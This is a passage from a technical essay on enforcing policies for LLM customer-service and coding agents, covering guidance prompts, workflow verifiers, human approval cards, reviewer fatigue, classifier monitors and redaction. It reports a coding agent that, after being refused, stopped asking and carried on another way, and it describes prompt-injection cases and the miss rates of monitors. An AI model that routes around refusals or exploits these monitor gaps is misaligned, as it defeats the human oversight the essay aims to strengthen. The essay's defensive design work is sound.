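| BPO | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7 million | 6.6 million |
| BPO | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7 million | 8.8 million |
| BPO | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2 million | 9.0 million |

Token use rose by 45–93% in five of the six tests and more than tripled for GPT-4.1 on BPO. Some of the increase probably comes from extra tool calls, since one playbook includes an instruction to query several specific sources instead of a single summary. The paper doesn't specify whether the token counts cover one task or many, so only the ratios are comparable between benchmarks.

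To find out which policies helped, Shlomov and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on BPO three times each with no policies, two policies and five policies. Average success rose from 46.2% to 71.8% and then to 78.2%.

| Policy | Type | Effect on individual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline questions that no available API can answer | Playbook | Five tasks went from 0 of 3 runs to 3 of 3 |
| 2. Warnings on 19 unreliable tools | Tool Guide | Two tasks went from 2 of 3 runs to 3 of 3, and another improved partially |
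| 3. Use several specific APIs for questions about several figures | Playbook | One task went from 0 of 3 runs to 3 of 3 |
| 4. Divide totals when the user asks for an average | Playbook | One task went from 0 of 3 runs to 3 of 3 |
| 5. Distinguish a missing ID from an unanswerable question | Playbook | No task of its own |

Across all tasks and runs, the agent passed 36 of 78 attempts without policies and 61 with all five. Policy 1 contributed most of the gain, with 15 of the 25 extra passes coming from the five tasks it fixed. Without policies, the agent had asked the user for an irrelevant ID or called unrelated APIs in those tasks.

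The paper's main text calls policy 1 an Intent Guard, which would have ended the run. The appendix lists it as a playbook that instructs the agent to decline, and the other four as playbooks or a Tool Guide. If the appendix is correct, the test measured only guidance and provides no evidence about how well CUGA's blocks or approvals work.

The evidence for the warnings in policy 2 is much weaker than for policy 1. The increase from two passes to three could easily be chance, and another task that the appendix lists as fixed fell back to two passes in the runs with all five policies.

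The paper mentions no tests on tasks that weren't used to write the policies, and its appendix lists each policy with the failure it addresses and the tasks it fixed. For example, Policy 4 fixed a question about the usual number of candidates, which the agent had answered with the total, 2,913, instead of dividing it by 40. The results show that a model can follow instructions written for a known problem, but the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. The results are still relevant in practice because operators also write guidance after seeing an agent fail, and customers do ask the same questions again.

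In one remaining failure, the agent should have declined a question about a particular job opening, but the question didn't match policy 1's triggers, so the agent called an unreliable tool. Shlomov and colleagues had written policy 5 for cases that policy 1 missed, with a lower similarity threshold (0.60 instead of 0.65), but the agent still failed this task in all three runs.

### Removing a tool from the list

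The same failure supports removing unreliable tools instead of warning about them. The agent called an unreliable tool in that task and sometimes in another, despite policy 2. Unless some task needed one of the 19 tools, leaving them out of the list would have been simpler and more reliable than adding 19 warnings, and would have shortened the prompt.

For R5, the shop can remove `delete_account` from the session's copy of the tool list before the first model call. The block stays in place because the model might still propose the tool, for instance if a customer's message contains the tool's name.

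The agent still needs instructions for handling customers' deletion requests. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* describes a recurring failure in which an agent calls a tool that has a suitable name but does something else.

This 2026 paper uses canary tools to detect such mistakes. These are decoys that an agent would call only if its reasoning had a particular weakness. The shop could add a harmless `close_account` tool to its test environment and count how often the agent calls it. A line in the system prompt, similar to CUGA's policy 1, would make those calls less likely: "You cannot delete accounts. If a customer asks, say that a member of staff will handle it."

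A similar approach would work less well for R3. The shop would hide `issue_refund` until `lookup_order` had returned a delivery date, but after a lookup for one order, the model could refund a different one, so the shop would still need the block. While the tool was hidden, the model also wouldn't know that it could make refunds and might tell the customer that they're impossible.

### Messages during the run

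A playbook contains the whole procedure, and the model has to work out which step comes next. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives that job to a second model, the verifier. Before deployment, GPT-5.4 turns the company's policy into a workflow graph. Each node is a step or a decision, with a condition that shows when it is complete, and the links show which nodes may follow. The graph for the retail tasks of τ²-bench has 104 nodes.

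The following happens each time the customer sends a message:

1. The verifier receives the policy, the tool specifications, the graph, the conversation and a record of the customer's open requests.
2. It updates the list of requests, in case the customer has added or dropped one.
3. For each request, it starts at the last recorded node and moves forward until it reaches a step that isn't complete.
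4. The software saves the new position and inserts a message that tells the agent what to do next.

The verifier accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, though it takes the customer's choices and consent from the conversation.

Suppose the shop used this system for refunds. The customer with the cracked espresso machine asks for a refund, and the verifier stops at the node that requires a delivery date. The software inserts "Call `lookup_order` for order 1187", and the agent does so. If the agent then proposes the refund, the software withholds the call because the verifier hasn't authorised it, and runs the verifier again. The verifier finds the delivery date in the tool result and authorises the refund if the other conditions hold. The agent then has to propose the refund again.

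The advisory mode that Kang and colleagues tested withholds changes only temporarily. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then lets further changes through until the customer writes again. When the researchers forced ten retries at each of 13 saved points, all 130 calls ran. The system also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails. A shop that used this mode would need a separate block for R2.

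The main test compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, the same team's earlier system, in which a model checks each data-changing call and can block it. GPT-5.4 was both the agent and the verifier. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in all four runs.

| τ²-bench domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
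| Retail (114 tasks) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The retail gain and PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks could be due to chance, but the telecom gain is too large for that. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of rules in each policy. In telecom, 27 of 50 requirements specify the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 in retail. Many telecom steps also happen on the customer's phone, so there is no tool call for a guard to block. For example, the agent tells the customer to switch off airplane mode.

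They also prove that even a perfect verifier can keep a procedure intact only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure. For R3, the first action that can break the rule is the refund call, so a check there is enough. The shop's rules resemble the retail policy, and the shop would probably gain little from a workflow graph.

Two further versions of the system show how much the graph and the verifier each contributed. One removed the verifier and put the graph in the agent's own prompt. The other kept the verifier but gave it the plain policy text instead of the graph. The table counts the tasks that required a database change and that the agent solved in all four runs. The test sets for retail and telecom are smaller.

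| Version | Airline (26 tasks) | Retail (36 tasks) | Telecom (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Verifier with plain policy | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Verifier with graph | 9 | 25 | 13 |

Giving the agent the complete workflow didn't help with these tasks, and in retail it seems to have hurt. The agent had the policy in every version, because τ²-bench puts it in the prompt. The improvement came from a message that named the next step at the right moment, and the verifier could choose that step well only when it had the graph. These results are better evidence than CUGA's, because GPT-5.4 built the graphs from the policy documents and tool specifications, not from a list of failed tasks.

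The verifier is expensive, however. It ran 7 to 11 times per conversation and cost $0.34 to $0.56. The average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35, including the time for the simulated customer. For a rule as simple as R3, ordinary code can insert a reminder at almost no cost when the customer has asked for a refund and the session contains no lookup for that order.

The verifier's guidance can also be wrong. On the telecom test set, 18 of 160 runs failed. In ten of those, the guidance was to transfer the customer to a person although the policy allowed a repair.

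### Whether guidance counts as enforcement

Shlomov and colleagues describe CUGA's playbooks as enforcing a workflow. They criticise other systems for relying on the model to follow instructions, which they say makes compliance "inherently probabilistic". But CUGA's playbooks and Tool Guides also reach the model as instructions, so the same criticism applies to them. Kang and colleagues say only that the configuration they tested steers the agent, and that it isn't mandatory enforcement.

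The stronger claim has some merit. The software always adds the playbook when a keyword matches, and the operator can use the log to show that the model received it. With an instruction in a long policy document, the operator has no record of when it was relevant. Some rules also apply where there is no tool call to block. For example, when an agent talks a customer through the settings on a phone, guidance may be the only way to influence the agent before it speaks.

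However, the agent can still ignore the guidance, as the BPO agent did when it called unreliable tools despite the warnings. PolicyGuide's telecom agent reached the right outcome in 142 of 160 runs, but it completed every required step in the right order in only 90. On 24 airline tasks, the agent had to refuse a forbidden change. It succeeded in all four runs of every task with PolicyGuard's blocks, and in all four runs of 22 tasks with PolicyGuide.

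Guidance can still make an agent harder to manipulate. When simulated customers lied about their eligibility, 8.7% of attacks succeeded against PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 20% against the unguarded agent. But 8.7% is too high for an error like paying the wrong card, which a few lines of code can rule out. These attacks came from customers trying to persuade the agent. The verifier reads tool results too, so a malicious delivery note would reach it and might influence the message it writes for the agent.

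Kaptein and colleagues therefore seem right not to count prompting as enforcement. The shop's policy should list R3's reminder and R3's block separately. If an auditor asks how the shop prevents refunds without a lookup, the shop should cite the block. Because of the reminder, the block seldom has to stop a refund.

### Conflicting instructions and long prompts

As the shop adds guidance, some instructions will eventually conflict. A manager might write "refund orders under $50 at once" in a playbook, while the description of `issue_refund` still requires a lookup. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) looks for conflicting instructions, among other defects, in the files that instruct coding agents, and uses a language model to detect them. There seems to be little evidence on how agents resolve such conflicts.

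R3's block limits the damage, because a model that follows the playbook gets a denial instead of making the refund. A cluster of R3 denials on cheap orders would also help the developers find the conflict. If a rule had only guidance, nobody might notice a conflict. The shop can avoid some conflicts by storing each rule's wording once and generating the playbook step, the tool description and the denial message from it, so that an edit changes all three.

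The other problem with adding guidance is that it makes prompts longer. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool definitions, the user's input, the model's reasoning and tool results share a limited context window, so an agent with many tools may run out of room before it finishes its task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports developers' complaints about prompts that reached about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were instructions for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* treats an instruction file of 200 lines or more as too long.

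Shorter guidance may work as well. When Hasan and colleagues removed the examples from their expanded descriptions, performance didn't fall significantly for any combination of model and task area. Some compact versions did as well as the full text, although no single set of parts was best in every case.

The position of the text also affects its cost. Providers can cache their processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it if that part hasn't changed since an earlier call. Kang and colleagues therefore put the policy, the graph and the other fixed text first, and 86–88% of the verifier's prompt tokens came from the cache. Adding a playbook to the system prompt halfway through a conversation changes the text near the start, so the provider has to process everything after it again. Adding a message at the end of the conversation avoids this. The shop should therefore set its tool descriptions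 at the start of a session and use short messages for anything that depends on later events.

Guidance also tends to remain after it is no longer needed. A new model may look up the delivery date without a reminder, but the reminder will stay in every prompt until somebody removes it. The shop can compare runs with and without a piece of guidance and delete it if it no longer prevents any denials.

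## Requiring approval before an action runs

R1 sends refunds over $500 to a member of staff because code can check the amount but not whether an espresso machine arrived cracked. `issue_refund` can't run until she decides, so up to that point approval protects the money as well as a block would. After that, the protection depends on how carefully she checked the claim.

### Pausing and resuming the run

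An approval takes five steps.

1. Detect the call. The enforcement point finds that the proposed refund meets R1's condition.
2. Save the run. The software stores the conversation, the proposed call with its arguments, and the session record that R3 relies on. These belong in a database, because the answer may take an hour and the server may restart in the meantime.
3. Show the request to someone with the authority to decide it. In the shop that is a member of staff, never the customer.
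4. Wait. The agent can tell the customer that a colleague is looking at the refund. If the customer then asks for a replacement instead, the software should withdraw the request.
5. Resume or refuse. After an approval, the software reloads the run and executes the stored call. After a refusal, the model receives a denial in place of the result.

When the software resumes, it shouldn't have the model propose the refund again, because the new proposal might differ from the one she accepted. It also shouldn't rerun the earlier steps, or the customer may get the same email twice. CUGA pauses before the generated code starts, so there is no half-finished program to save.

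Refusals need more careful design than approvals, because a refused agent may look for another route. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approval requests and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people either refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. For the shop, that means one button for "not this call" and another for "no refund on this order", with a deterministic check to enforce the second.

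### What the approver needs to see

R1's card for the espresso machine could look like this:

```
REFUND OVER $500 (rule R1)

Action           Refund $620.00 to the card ending 4417
Order 1187       Espresso machine, $620.00, delivered 2 days ago
Refunded before  $0.00
Result           Customer gets the full price back and keeps the machine
Customer wrote   "It arrived cracked and I want my money back."
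Checks passed    R2 (paying card), R3 (delivery date)
Not verified     The damage. No photo received.
Reversible?      Only if the customer agrees to pay it back
Expires          In 2 hours, or if the order or its refunds change

[Approve $620.00]  [Ask for a photo]
[Refuse this call]  [No refund on this order]
```

The amounts, the card and the delivery date come from the shop's own records because an injected delivery note could affect what the approver reads if the model wrote the summary. The customer's words appear as a quotation because a customer can easily write that a manager has already agreed. The line on reversibility follows another recommendation by Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners consider both the kind of action and whether they could undo it.

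Many real approval cards show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, lists uninformative requests as a factor in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of the approval card matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look normal, so someone can see the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step and the user's restriction.

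Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four cards.

| What the card showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

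More information prevented many mistakes but took more than twice as long to read. The last card only put together facts that were already in the log, as the "Result" line does on R1's card. Its advantage over the log could be chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers using either card let through 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

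### Binding, expiry and changes during the wait

Suppose the card waits for 40 minutes, and meanwhile the customer phones the shop and a colleague refunds $200 for the damage. The first staff member then approves the original refund, which made sense before the order changed. If the software simply runs the stored call, the customer receives $820 for a $620 machine.

To prevent this, the approval should cover one exact call, like a customer's confirmation in LEANGUARD. Hossain and colleagues also check again if the arguments change after the review, and the shop needs to do the same for the facts on the card. Before it runs the refund, the software confirms that

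- the tool and every argument match the card,
- the order's price, paying card and earlier refunds are unchanged,
- the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it, and
- every other rule still allows the call.

Here the second test fails because the total of earlier refunds has risen from $0 to $200. The software cancels the request and sends the agent the reason. If the agent then proposes refunding the remaining $420, R1 applies again because the total on the order is still above $500, and the new card shows both payments.

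The tests and the payment should run in a single database transaction, as with two refunds proposed at once. Marking the approval as used in the same transaction also prevents a second payment if someone double-clicks or two staff members approve the same card.

A change that doesn't affect the decision, such as a new email address, shouldn't cancel the approval. If the balance in the shop's payment account has dropped below $620, the decision is still sound but the payment can't go through. The software can try again until the approval expires, but it mustn't send a smaller amount that nobody approved.

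Comparing facts catches only the changes that the developers thought of, so an approval also needs an expiry time. The two-hour limit on the card is a guess, which the shop can improve using the log of how long requests wait and how often orders change meanwhile. When a request expires, the action does not run, and the system should tell the agent that nobody has decided. If the agent receives only "refused", it may tell the customer that the shop has rejected the claim.

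### Per call, per session or per tool

Designers have to decide what triggers an approval request and how much the answer covers. For R1, a condition on the amount triggers the request, and the answer covers one call. Other systems make different choices.

GitLab, a software development platform, has a beta feature that triggers approval requests by tool. According to its *Agent tool governance*, an administrator gives each tool one of three modes. "Always Allow" runs the tool silently, "Always Deny" hides it from the agent, and "Always Ask" pauses for approval on every call. The approval card shows the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject. GitLab doesn't list the exact arguments among the card's contents, so the card may resemble the weakest one in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

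A mode that applies to a whole tool is easy to set and audit. A project can tighten but not loosen the rule it inherits from its group. However, these modes can't express R1, because "Always Ask" on `issue_refund` would also require a person to approve a $12 refund for a broken cup.

An administrator should also test what the settings do. GitLab's table of defaults lists tools that write or delete as requiring approval, but the text below it states that a tool without any rule defaults to "Always Allow". None of the three modes affects agents that run in CI/CD runners, the servers that build and test code automatically. If the governance service fails, the agent receives no tools.

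CUGA also requests approval based on the tool being called, but each decision covers a piece of generated code. If that code calls `issue_refund` in a loop over 50 orders, one approval could release 50 refunds, and the amounts may not be known until the code runs. A shop using such an agent would also need R1's check inside the refund function. Shlomov and colleagues offer automatic approval as an option, but the pause provides no protection when it is used.

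An approval for a whole session covers later calls that nobody has seen. It suits a developer who is watching an agent make dozens of small edits that version control can undo. Even then it may cover too much. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. In the shop, a session is one customer's conversation. If the approval for the espresso machine also covered later refunds, a customer whose first claim was genuine could then make a false one without anyone reviewing it.

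"Always allow" buttons go further because the permission outlasts the session. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out that these clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that the products they studied have no principled way to narrow it again. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't infer from ten approvals that the person wants the eleventh call to run without review.

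### How well people review

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their diligence, so they may review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

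Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate proves little by itself. Whether users refuse the harmful ones matters more.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

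Developers on real projects may well catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers worked in a study environment where a wrong click could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also published the result to explain a change in its product. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

People without a software background made similar mistakes at a lower rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

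| How the software handled permissions | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| It followed the person's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Not all of these approvals were errors, because some people may have welcomed the extra help. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for instance. Still, the second row suggests that fewer requests may not make people more careful. The model had removed only necessary actions, so seven of the ten remaining requests were for something the user hadn't asked for. People spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 when they saw all 18, but approved slightly more of them.

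The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Selection explains part of the difference, since anyone who chose "never" for a category no longer saw actions in it, but it can't explain everything, because this group also blocked the smallest share overall. The comparison is less reliable because Yan assigned some of the group's members after the random assignment had ended.

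If we use these measured error rates for R1 and keep the other invented figures from the earlier estimate, approval looks less attractive compared with letting everything through, which costs $31 per flagged refund.

| Reviewers | Violations accepted | Legitimate requests refused | Cost per flagged refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 10% | 0% | $6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best card | 24% | 14% | $16 |
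| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% | 8% | $23 |
| Anthropic's testers | 86% | Not measured | At least $30 |

None of these people were judging refunds, so the amounts are only a guide. But an inattentive reviewer costs almost as much as having no rule, and whether R1 is worth having may depend on the quality of the card.

### The reviewer's day

Suppose the shop used a setting like "Always Ask" for every refund and made 400 refunds a day. At 45 seconds each, which is a little longer than people needed for the full log in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the reviews take

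400 × 45 s = 18,000 s = 5 hours.

At 8 seconds each, the pace in Yan's study, the approval requests would take 53 minutes. A staff member with other work to do could save four hours a day by not reading them.

Customers wait longer than 45 seconds because requests arrive unevenly. Over an eight-hour day, one reviewer would be busy for a fraction ρ = 5/8 of the time. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts as 45 × ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds, or 75 seconds. On a sale day with 600 requests, ρ rises to 0.94 and the average wait to about 11 minutes, which is nine times as long for 50% more requests. The pressure to click faster is greatest on the days with the most refunds.

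If only 40 of the 400 refunds exceed $500, R1's condition reduces the work to half an hour.

### A person or an automatic denial

Designers disagree about whether a system should ask a person to approve a call that might be wrong, or deny it automatically and have the agent find a safer way. Sapien takes the second approach by returning denials to the agent.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that a person, rather than a model, should approve an agent's actions. They say users' instructions are vague and some of the information needed to judge an action exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't infer it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that judges it. Of the 21 production systems they analysed in April 2026, 15 requested approval at run time and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

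Their last point is now outdated. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, so a model (the classifier) now judges the riskier calls in those sessions. The popularity of approval requests also shows only that companies offer them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 80 of its 290 incidents, the user had let actions run without any approval request, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of them per session.

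The argument about missing information is stronger, and Anthropic's results support it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool results, which could contain injected text. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reviews those flags. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

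| Test of the classifier | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

With only 52 cases, the true rate in the second row could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may be far higher when instructions are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of another test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. That test used deliberately ambiguous requests and an earlier version of the product, and another Claude model labeled most of the 253 actions. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it fits the explanation that the classifier fails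 when the user's wishes are unclear.

The argument for automatic denial is that people approve many dangerous commands that an automatic check would block. Auto mode blocked 800 of the dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Adding those testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

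The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Auto mode hands over to a person after repeated denials, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For a given rule, the choice between automatic denial and human approval should depend on whether the agent has another acceptable way to do its task and whether a person has information that the software lacks. A coding agent that may not publish a report on a public website can usually find a private place for it, so an automatic denial does little harm. With R1, the refund is the task, so denying it leaves the customer with a broken machine, while a member of staff can look at a photo or decide to be generous.

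The shop also couldn't use auto mode's classifier for R1. Like Google Cloud's policy engine, the classifier treats the user as trusted, and the shop's user is the customer.

### When approval has become a formality

The shop can find most of the warning signs in its log:

- The approver decides faster than anyone could read the card, or takes as long over $5,000 as over $510.
- Approvals come in bursts, seconds apart.
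- Refusals become rarer as the shift goes on.
- Nobody ever asks for a photo or opens the order.
- Staff ask for standing permissions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed its requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, according to Anthropic.

The shop can test its staff more directly by copying Anthropic's experiment. It occasionally puts a false request in the queue, such as a refund larger than the price of the order, and makes sure the payment can't run. If staff refuse all 30 of 30 such requests, the shop can be fairly confident that they miss fewer than one in ten of that kind. Staff should know that the tests exist, so that they don't feel tricked when they first fail one.

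If the tests go badly, the first remedy is to require approval for fewer actions. Code can settle some cases before they reach a person, for example by rejecting a refund that exceeds the order's price. Yan's results suggest that shorter queues save time but don't necessarily make reviewers more careful, so the shop should repeat the tests after the change.

Batching means that staff review several requests together, perhaps at 11:00 and 16:00. This interrupts them less often, and three refunds to one address look more suspicious when seen together. However, customers wait longer, and an "approve all" button would remove the benefit. A coding agent can present a whole plan for approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, perhaps because a plan gives them more to consider. They may also reject plans because of taste, so the higher rate doesn't show that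 they notice more dangers.

Sampling works for actions the shop can undo. The software lets them run, and a person checks a random share afterwards. A 5% sample of 400 actions is 20 checks, which take 15 minutes. It would miss most one-off mistakes, but if the same fault affects 40 actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Sampling doesn't suit large refunds because they are too hard to recover.

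Delegated review gives the decision to another person or a model. A second member of staff can take over after the first has answered 50 requests, because Anthropic's testers had almost stopped paying attention by then. A model can also do part of the review. Claude Code's agent hooks, which Anthropic labels experimental, start a second agent that can read files to verify a condition before it returns a decision. For R1, such an agent could compare the customer's photo with the product and add its findings to the card. If the agent can refuse a refund or pass it to a person, but not approve it, a customer who deceives the agent still has to convince that person.

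## Reformatting and redacting outputs

After a staff member approves the $620 refund and `issue_refund` runs, the agent still has to tell the customer. Its reply may contain the full card number, copied from the order record, and R4 requires the shop to mask it. But changing the reply can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending the refund to the wrong card.

The software can also change a tool's result before the model reads it, but mistakes there can do more harm. A model that lacks a detail from the order record may guess and propose the wrong refund, whereas a customer who notices a detail missing from a reply can ask for it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles tool results and replies separately, with one hook event that fires after a tool call and a display-only event that runs while the model's text streams. Google Cloud uses a product called Model Armor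 to mask personal data in responses, not the engine that evaluates tool calls.

### Templates, Markdown and schemas

CUGA's Output Formatter has three modes, which Marreed, Adi and colleagues, in *Introducing CUGA Policies*, list as follows:

- `direct` replaces the reply with a fixed template.
- `markdown` has a language model restructure the reply with headings, lists and emphasis.
- `json_schema` has a language model extract data from the reply into a JSON schema, which sets the fields, types and allowed values.

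Replacing an agent's message with a fixed template can't leak a card number, but the template may be false. Suppose the shop sends "Your refund is on its way" whenever the agent's message contains the keyword "refund". If the agent writes "I couldn't issue the refund because the payment service is down", the customer receives the template instead, even though no refund was issued.

In the other two modes, the model may drop a condition or merge two amounts as it rewrites the reply. A schema constrains the form of the data but doesn't ensure that the data is true. One sample schema from Marreed and colleagues requires a status of "success", "error" or "partial". If a refund is still waiting for approval under R1, none of these fits well, but the model has to pick one.

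It isn't clear how often CUGA's formatter makes such mistakes. Shlomov and colleagues tested five policies separately on BPO, but none was an Output Formatter, so those gains aren't evidence about the formatter.

The shop can avoid most of these errors if ordinary code chooses the template and fills it in from the session record:

| Refund status in the record | Reply |
|---|---|
| Paid | "We have refunded {amount} for order {order} to the card ending {last4}." |
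| Awaiting approval | "A colleague is reviewing your refund for order {order}. We have not sent it yet." |
| Denied | "We have not issued this refund for order {order}. A member of staff will contact you." |
| Anything else | "We are checking your refund for order {order} and will email you the result." |

The last row covers timeouts, after which the payment may or may not have gone through, and any status the developers forgot.

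### Validation with a retry

Sometimes another program, such as the shop's accounting system, reads the output. Docker's *Structured Output* describes a setting that constrains an agent's responses to a schema, and Snowflake's *Structured output* describes software that validates the final output against one. Celigo, an integration platform, validates the response before releasing it. If validation fails, the record produces an error and no partial JSON reaches the next system.

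Before giving up, the software can ask the model to try again:

1. Check the output against the schema.
2. If it fails, send the model the output and the exact error, such as "`amount` must be a number, not '$620'".
3. Check the new version. After two failed retries, return an error or a fixed template.

The retry should repeat only the formatting. If the software reran the agent's whole turn, the agent might call `issue_refund` again. The accounting system also mustn't treat a formatting error as a failed refund, because the money may already have moved.

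Schema validation rejects "$620" where the schema requires a number, but it accepts 260 even if that is the wrong amount. To catch that error, code has to compare the amount with the session record. A schema can help with R4 by limiting a `card_last4` field to four digits, so the field can't hold a full card number. A free-text `message` field still needs masking because it could contain the full number.

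### Masking the card number

For R4, the developers could write a short function that finds numbers of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces and hyphens:

```python
CARD = re.compile(r"\b(?:\d[ -]?){12,18}\d\b")

def mask(match):
    digits = re.sub(r"\D", "", match.group())
    if passes_luhn(digits):
        return "**** " + digits[-4:]
    return match.group()

reply = CARD.sub(mask, reply)
```

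Before masking, the reply is:

```
We have refunded $620.00 for order 1187 to card 4000 0000 0001 4417.
The courier's reference for the damage is 7391 0042 8856 1203.
```

Afterwards, it is:

```
We have refunded $620.00 for order 1187 to card **** 4417.
The courier's reference for the damage is 7391 0042 8856 1203.
```

`passes_luhn` applies the Luhn checksum, a test that payment card numbers normally pass and about nine in ten random numbers fail. The courier's reference fails the test, so it stays readable, but roughly one in ten such references would pass and lose most of their digits. The card's last four digits remain so the customer can see which card received the money.

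This function can miss a card number that comes right after another number. If the model writes "Order 1187 4000 0000 0001 4417", the pattern matches the first 16 digits, which include the order number and fail the checksum, so the function leaves the whole card number in the reply. The shop can fix this case by first searching for the exact number of the card that paid for the order, which it has in its payment database. The pattern then only has to catch other cards, such as one the customer typed.

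The software should also store the masked reply in the conversation history and the log. Otherwise the full number goes back to the model with the next message, and the model may repeat it.

### How often redaction fails

Names are harder to find than card numbers because they have no fixed format. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four redactors on 100 synthetic résumés, which contained 900 personal details to remove and 600 work-related terms to keep.

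| Redactor | Details removed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, plus the résumé owner's known name | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, with extra patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| A name-recognition model alone, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The patterns missed all 100 names given as references. All four redactors kept all 600 work-related terms, but the three that use a model needed a list of exceptions because the model treated "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Even the slowest redactor added little time to a typical model call of 9,120 ms.

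The 100% scores probably overstate accuracy on real text because the résumés share one layout and their references come from a list of only five names. Yashwant and colleagues also give each distinct value its own numbered placeholder so that the model can tell people apart, but "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes person 1 and "Andre" becomes person 2. A model could mistake one customer for two.

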